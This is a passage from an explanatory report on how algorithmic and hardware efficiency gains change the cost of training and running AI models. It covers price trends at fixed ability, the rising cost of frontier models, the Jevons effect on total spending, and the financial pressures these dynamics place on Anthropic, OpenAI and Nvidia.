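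Ho and Whitfill propose the experiments on budgets, model sizes and data, and Davidson asks companies to publish the comparison between years. The experiments on model size and yearly progress are hard for outsiders to do, because a convincing test would need training runs close to the size of those for the largest models.

Trammell's experiment with teams of agents is much cheaper. He suggests using the NanoGPT contest, where a record run takes about 80 seconds on eight H100s. Ten thousand such runs would need about 1,800 chip-hours, or $3,600 at $2 an hour, plus the cost of running the agents. The fixed time limit separates the effect of adding agents from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. However, tests on such a small model can't show whether the agents' discoveries would help in a large one.

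## What do efficiency gains do to prices and spending?

Efficiency gains make any given AI ability cheaper every year, yet the leading companies keep spending more on computing. "The cost of AI" can mean at least three things, which don't all move in the same direction.

| Cost | What stays the same | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to a fixed ability | The ability | Falls about 4-fold |
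| Running a model at a fixed ability | The benchmark score | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
| Running the best model available | Nothing but its rank | Rises 3- to 18-fold |

### Training to a fixed ability

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a training run. If software needs 3 times less compute each year for the same result, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much calculation, the cost of repeating that result falls by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year:

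after one year: $100 million ÷ 4.2 ≈ $24 million

after two years: $100 million ÷ 4.2² ≈ $5.7 million

The calculation covers only the final training run, and it assumes that both trends continue at a steady rate, that their effects multiply and that utilisation stays the same. The result depends most on the software rate. If that rate were 10-fold a year, which is Anson Ho's guess for all training, the cost would be $7 million after one year and $0.5 million after two.

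The chip figure can also be wrong in a given year, because a company that rents chips pays the market price. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30 percent by May 2026 because supply was tight. A company that rented the same kind of chip a year later at the higher price would pay $43 million instead of $24 million.

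This curve describes followers, which repeat a result another company has already reached. A company that wants to lead has to develop abilities nobody has reached yet, so it spends its savings on a better model. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei argued that companies usually respond to such savings by spending more on training. At the 3.5-fold yearly growth in training cost on Epoch AI's dashboard, the leader's training spending rises from $100 million to $350 million after one year and $1.2 billion after two. Together with the 4.2-fold gain in efficiency, this increases its effective compute about 15-fold a year.

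### Running a model at a fixed ability

Users pay for inference, so the second curve matters more to them. METR (2026) calls the underlying measure "expenditure at fixed score", the minimum spending needed for a model to reach a chosen score. It is undefined for a model that can't reach that score at any price.

The price per token is a poor substitute for the price of a task, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same task. The number of tokens in a given text also varies between models. According to Anthropic's price page, quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the tokenizer in recent Claude models produces about 30 percent more tokens for the same text. If the price per token is unchanged, the same text costs about 30 percent more.

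*The Price of Progress* avoids this problem by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues took the number of tokens each model used from Epoch AI and multiplied it by the lowest price on offer, which they recovered from archived web pages dating from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where another point is harder to gain. β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a given score. The main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since cost-conscious customers would choose among those.

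The price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science test, and 11.7-fold on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, it fell 4.7-fold, but the 90 percent interval is 0.7 to 32, so the data can't rule out that prices rose.

### How much of the fall comes from algorithms?

A price can fall because the work takes less computation, because chips get cheaper or because sellers accept a smaller profit. To exclude changes in profit, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the chips. The researchers then divided the fall in prices by the yearly improvement in chips, which they estimated at 1.43-fold, and attributed the rest to algorithms.

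| Test | Fall in price, all models | Fall in price, open models | Left for algorithms | Competition (all ÷ open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Both tests give a factor of about 3 for algorithms, though the 90 percent intervals run from about 1.5 to 7 or 8. "Algorithms" here includes better training data and distillation.

The chip figure is slightly off, but this makes little difference to the result. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar improves by around 30 percent a year, but treat it as a 30 percent fall in cost, which is a larger change. Dividing by 1.3 instead would raise the result to about 3.6, while dividing by Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 1.49 would lower it to about 3.1.

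The assumption about open models is less certain. If hosts sold access at a loss to win customers, or started with high margins that later shrank, then competition caused some of the price drop credited to algorithms.

The choice of models matters even more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the price of a given GPQA score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, which is less than cheaper chips alone should have produced. Their explanation, that many developers aim for speed or for abilities the benchmark does not measure, is plausible. The factor of 3 describes the best available deals rather than the typical model. A careful buyer would look at those deals, but selecting models for their price and score also favours those that happened to do well on this test.

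### How unevenly prices fall

Prices fall much faster for some abilities than for others. In *The Price of Progress*, the cost of GPQA scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of scores in the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. In an analysis with data up to early 2025, Epoch AI found an even wider spread, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year across six benchmarks. Some of its price data show where such numbers come from:

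| Ability | First price per million tokens | Later price | Fall | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's score on the knowledge test MMLU | $60 (November 2021) | $0.07 (October 2024) | 860-fold in 35 months | 10-fold |
| GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond | $37.50 (March 2023) | $0.12 (December 2024) | 310-fold in 21 months | 27-fold |
| GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond | $7.50 (May 2024) | $0.12 (December 2024) | 63-fold in 7 months | 1,200-fold |

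The last column uses only the first and last prices. Epoch AI instead fitted a line through all the models at each level, and found that the price of GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year. The steepest rate covers only seven months and four models, which is too little evidence to expect it to continue for a year. Both GPQA series end with the same small Microsoft model, Phi 4. If its developers had prepared it unusually well for this kind of question, both rates would be too high.

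Epoch AI has since become more cautious about these data. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that the data leave out the long outputs of reasoning models and are probably unusually vulnerable to training aimed at benchmarks. Epoch AI now estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year, in line with *The Price of Progress*. For example, a score of about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model had a higher price per token, so the cost fell about 3-fold in eight months, or 5-fold a year.

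The trend could slow. Very small models may never be able to do general work as agents, however well developers distil them, and heavily distilled models seem unreliable outside the tests they do well on.

Studies that don't hold ability constant find much slower price declines. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or fall 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. These estimates track the price per token within each tier, so they don't account for how much better cheap models became between 2024 and 2026.

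A company's costs can also fall without any change in its prices. The Information's *Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack, OpenAI Cuts Inference Costs in Half* (2026) reports that internal optimisations had cut OpenAI's inference costs by more than half. A company can keep such a saving as profit or use the freed chips for something else, unless competition forces it to lower its prices.

### Running the best model

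The newest abilities became more expensive to use, even as older ones became cheaper. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. The range is rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record-holders.

The best models were often larger, and they wrote far more reasoning before they answered. If the price of inference falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI reasoning test.

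Extra spending also accounts for some of the progress. With the cost of the test held constant, GPQA scores improved at about half the usual rate. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and software engineering, where record scores rose 12 to 14 percent faster than the cost-adjusted trend. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run, may have helped more with these tasks.

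In everyday use, bills also grow because people give models larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from longer reasoning about the same task. A model uses more tokens to do a day's programming than to fix a single line, but the work it replaces is also more expensive. Larger tasks can't explain the rising cost of benchmarks such as GPQA, where the questions stay the same.

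The high cost of a new ability may not last. Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning works largely by getting models to think for longer, which adds a lasting cost because users pay for inference every time. Epoch AI replies that this cost is temporary. If a job costs $50,000 with the first model able to do it and prices fall 10-fold a year, it will cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If prices fall 5-fold a year, it will cost $2,000 after two years. Both arguments can be right, since each ability gets cheaper while customers move on to newer and more expensive ones.

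### Why cheaper AI can raise total spending

In the 19th century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines made power from coal cheaper, so people used it more widely. In the strong form of this effect, now known as the Jevons effect or Jevons paradox, use grows so much that total consumption of the resource rises despite the better efficiency. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI tokens, describes how people apply Jevons's observation to AI.

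Whether that happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly use responds to price. In a simple model, where P is the price and k is a constant:

use = k × P^(−ε)

spending = P × use = k × P^(1−ε)

If ε is above 1, a lower price raises spending. If it is below 1, use still grows but spending falls. For a price that falls to a fifth, as it might in one year:

| Elasticity | Use | Spending |
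|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as much | 45 percent of the old level |
| 1 | 5 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 11 times as much | 2.2 times the old level |

Likewise, if each task needs a fifth as much compute as before, total demand for chips rises only if people run more than five times as many tasks.

*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which studies the use of AI to evaluate work, warns against treating the Jevons effect as a law, because the elasticity of demand for AI also depends on what else a task costs. If a company pays $1 for an AI's draft and $9 for a person to check it, a 90 percent fall in the AI price cuts the total from $10 to $9.10, and the company has little reason to order more. If the AI does the whole job, the same fall cuts the total by 90 percent. Agents that need less supervision should therefore make demand more elastic.

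There is little direct evidence on elasticity. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Demand was inelastic overall, because companies with important tasks kept using expensive models. But some very cheap and fast models showed signs of a Jevons effect, as people built them into more products and gave them longer texts. Very low prices did not raise demand for models that users found unreliable.

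*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that the number of tokens coding agents used per request rose from 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while the price for a given quality fell. But the estimated effect of price on token use was close to zero, and its sign depended on the statistical method. People give more capable models more complex work, so it is hard to tell whether users responded to the price or to the quality.

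The same problem affects a claim by Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao. He said use rose far more than the price cut for Claude Opus 4.5 would have warranted, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Opus 4.5 cost a third as much as the model before it, so use had to more than triple to raise revenue. But it was also a better model, so some customers would have used it more than the earlier one even at the old price.

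### Nvidia's fall and what followed

On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Many investors reasoned that if DeepSeek could train a leading model for $5.6 million, developers would need far fewer chips. That follows only if developers keep the same goals and spend less to reach them.

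Spending has risen even as AI has become more efficient. By July 2025, Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, more than any company before it. Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, grew about 70 percent in 2025, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that these companies expected similar growth that year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected total for 2026 at nearly $700 billion and called the pattern a "Classic Jevons Paradox", in which greater efficiency increases total use of a resource.

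Spending by the leading AI developers grew faster still. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis from November, puts OpenAI's growth at 3-fold a year. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $40 billion a year, 92 times as much as in 2023. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

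OpenAI's spending plans also grew as its software improved. In June 2026, it was reported to have halved its inference costs. In August, it expected to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030, up from an earlier forecast of $665 billion, according to unnamed sources cited by 龙 in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*.

This record clearly contradicts the forecast that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. It is weaker evidence for the Jevons effect, because spending could have grown for other reasons. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI more than quadrupled in 2025 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). If the price of a given ability fell 5- to 10-fold that year and lower prices caused all the growth, the formula gives an elasticity of 1.6 to 1.9. But newer models could also do work that earlier ones could not do at any price. If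 better models caused most of the growth, the true elasticity could be below 1.

But efficiency and ability partly overlap as causes, because many of the newer abilities depend on long reasoning, which would have been too expensive for most customers at 2023 prices. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that falling costs made new uses of agents worthwhile. Cheaper inference was probably necessary for the growth in spending, even if it would not have been enough without better models.

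Much of the spending also anticipates future demand, because companies order data centres years in advance. Current demand seems real too. The combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarises a May estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. The higher price of chip-hours is consistent with a shortage.

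### Could savings still reduce spending?

Customers may decide that a cheaper model is good enough. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that companies were starting to notice their bills. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said that some open models were just as good.

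If most customers stopped needing the best model, the second cost curve would determine what they paid. The bill for a business that ran the same tasks every year would fall 5- to 10-fold each year, and AI companies would have to find 5 to 10 times as much work just to keep their revenue constant. So far, new tasks have more than made up for the lower prices.

Competition can also hurt the leaders while total use keeps growing, because the growth in use that the Jevons effect describes doesn't ensure that sellers make a profit. In the training example, a follower matches the leader's ability a year later for $24 million instead of $100 million. The leader therefore has about a year to earn back the extra $76 million it spent before the follower can undercut it. Faster catch-up would shorten that period.

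Anthropic's accounts show some of this pressure. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and charitable donations, fell from 19 to 15 percent. With the same usage but no price cuts, the margin would have been about 18 percent.

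Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic's compute costs rose from 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter to 58 percent in the third. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to expensive computing, not lower prices. It bought about half of its compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. The percentages include compute for research and training, so they do not show that serving customers became less profitable. TechCrunch, which found the figures in the filing, considered the increase more likely to be temporary than a lasting problem.

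The greater danger is that revenue could fall while costs stay fixed. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, and expects about half to fall due before the end of 2030. The company warns in its filing that customers pay mainly for what they use and that much of its revenue is not under long-term contract (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*). If prices fell faster than use grew, its revenue would shrink, but it would still have to pay for the data centres.

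Cheap competitors have not yet taken most of the market. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although many of the Chinese models are inexpensive and only months behind. Customers evidently still pay a large premium for the best models, or for suppliers they trust. That premium would shrink if the cheaper models became good enough for most work.

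Spending could also slow for lack of money, whatever happens to efficiency. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. In May, it had estimated total AI investment at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world economy. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, increasing their compute 4-fold a year would require investment to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. If investment levelled off, developers would depend much more on software gains to keep improving their models.
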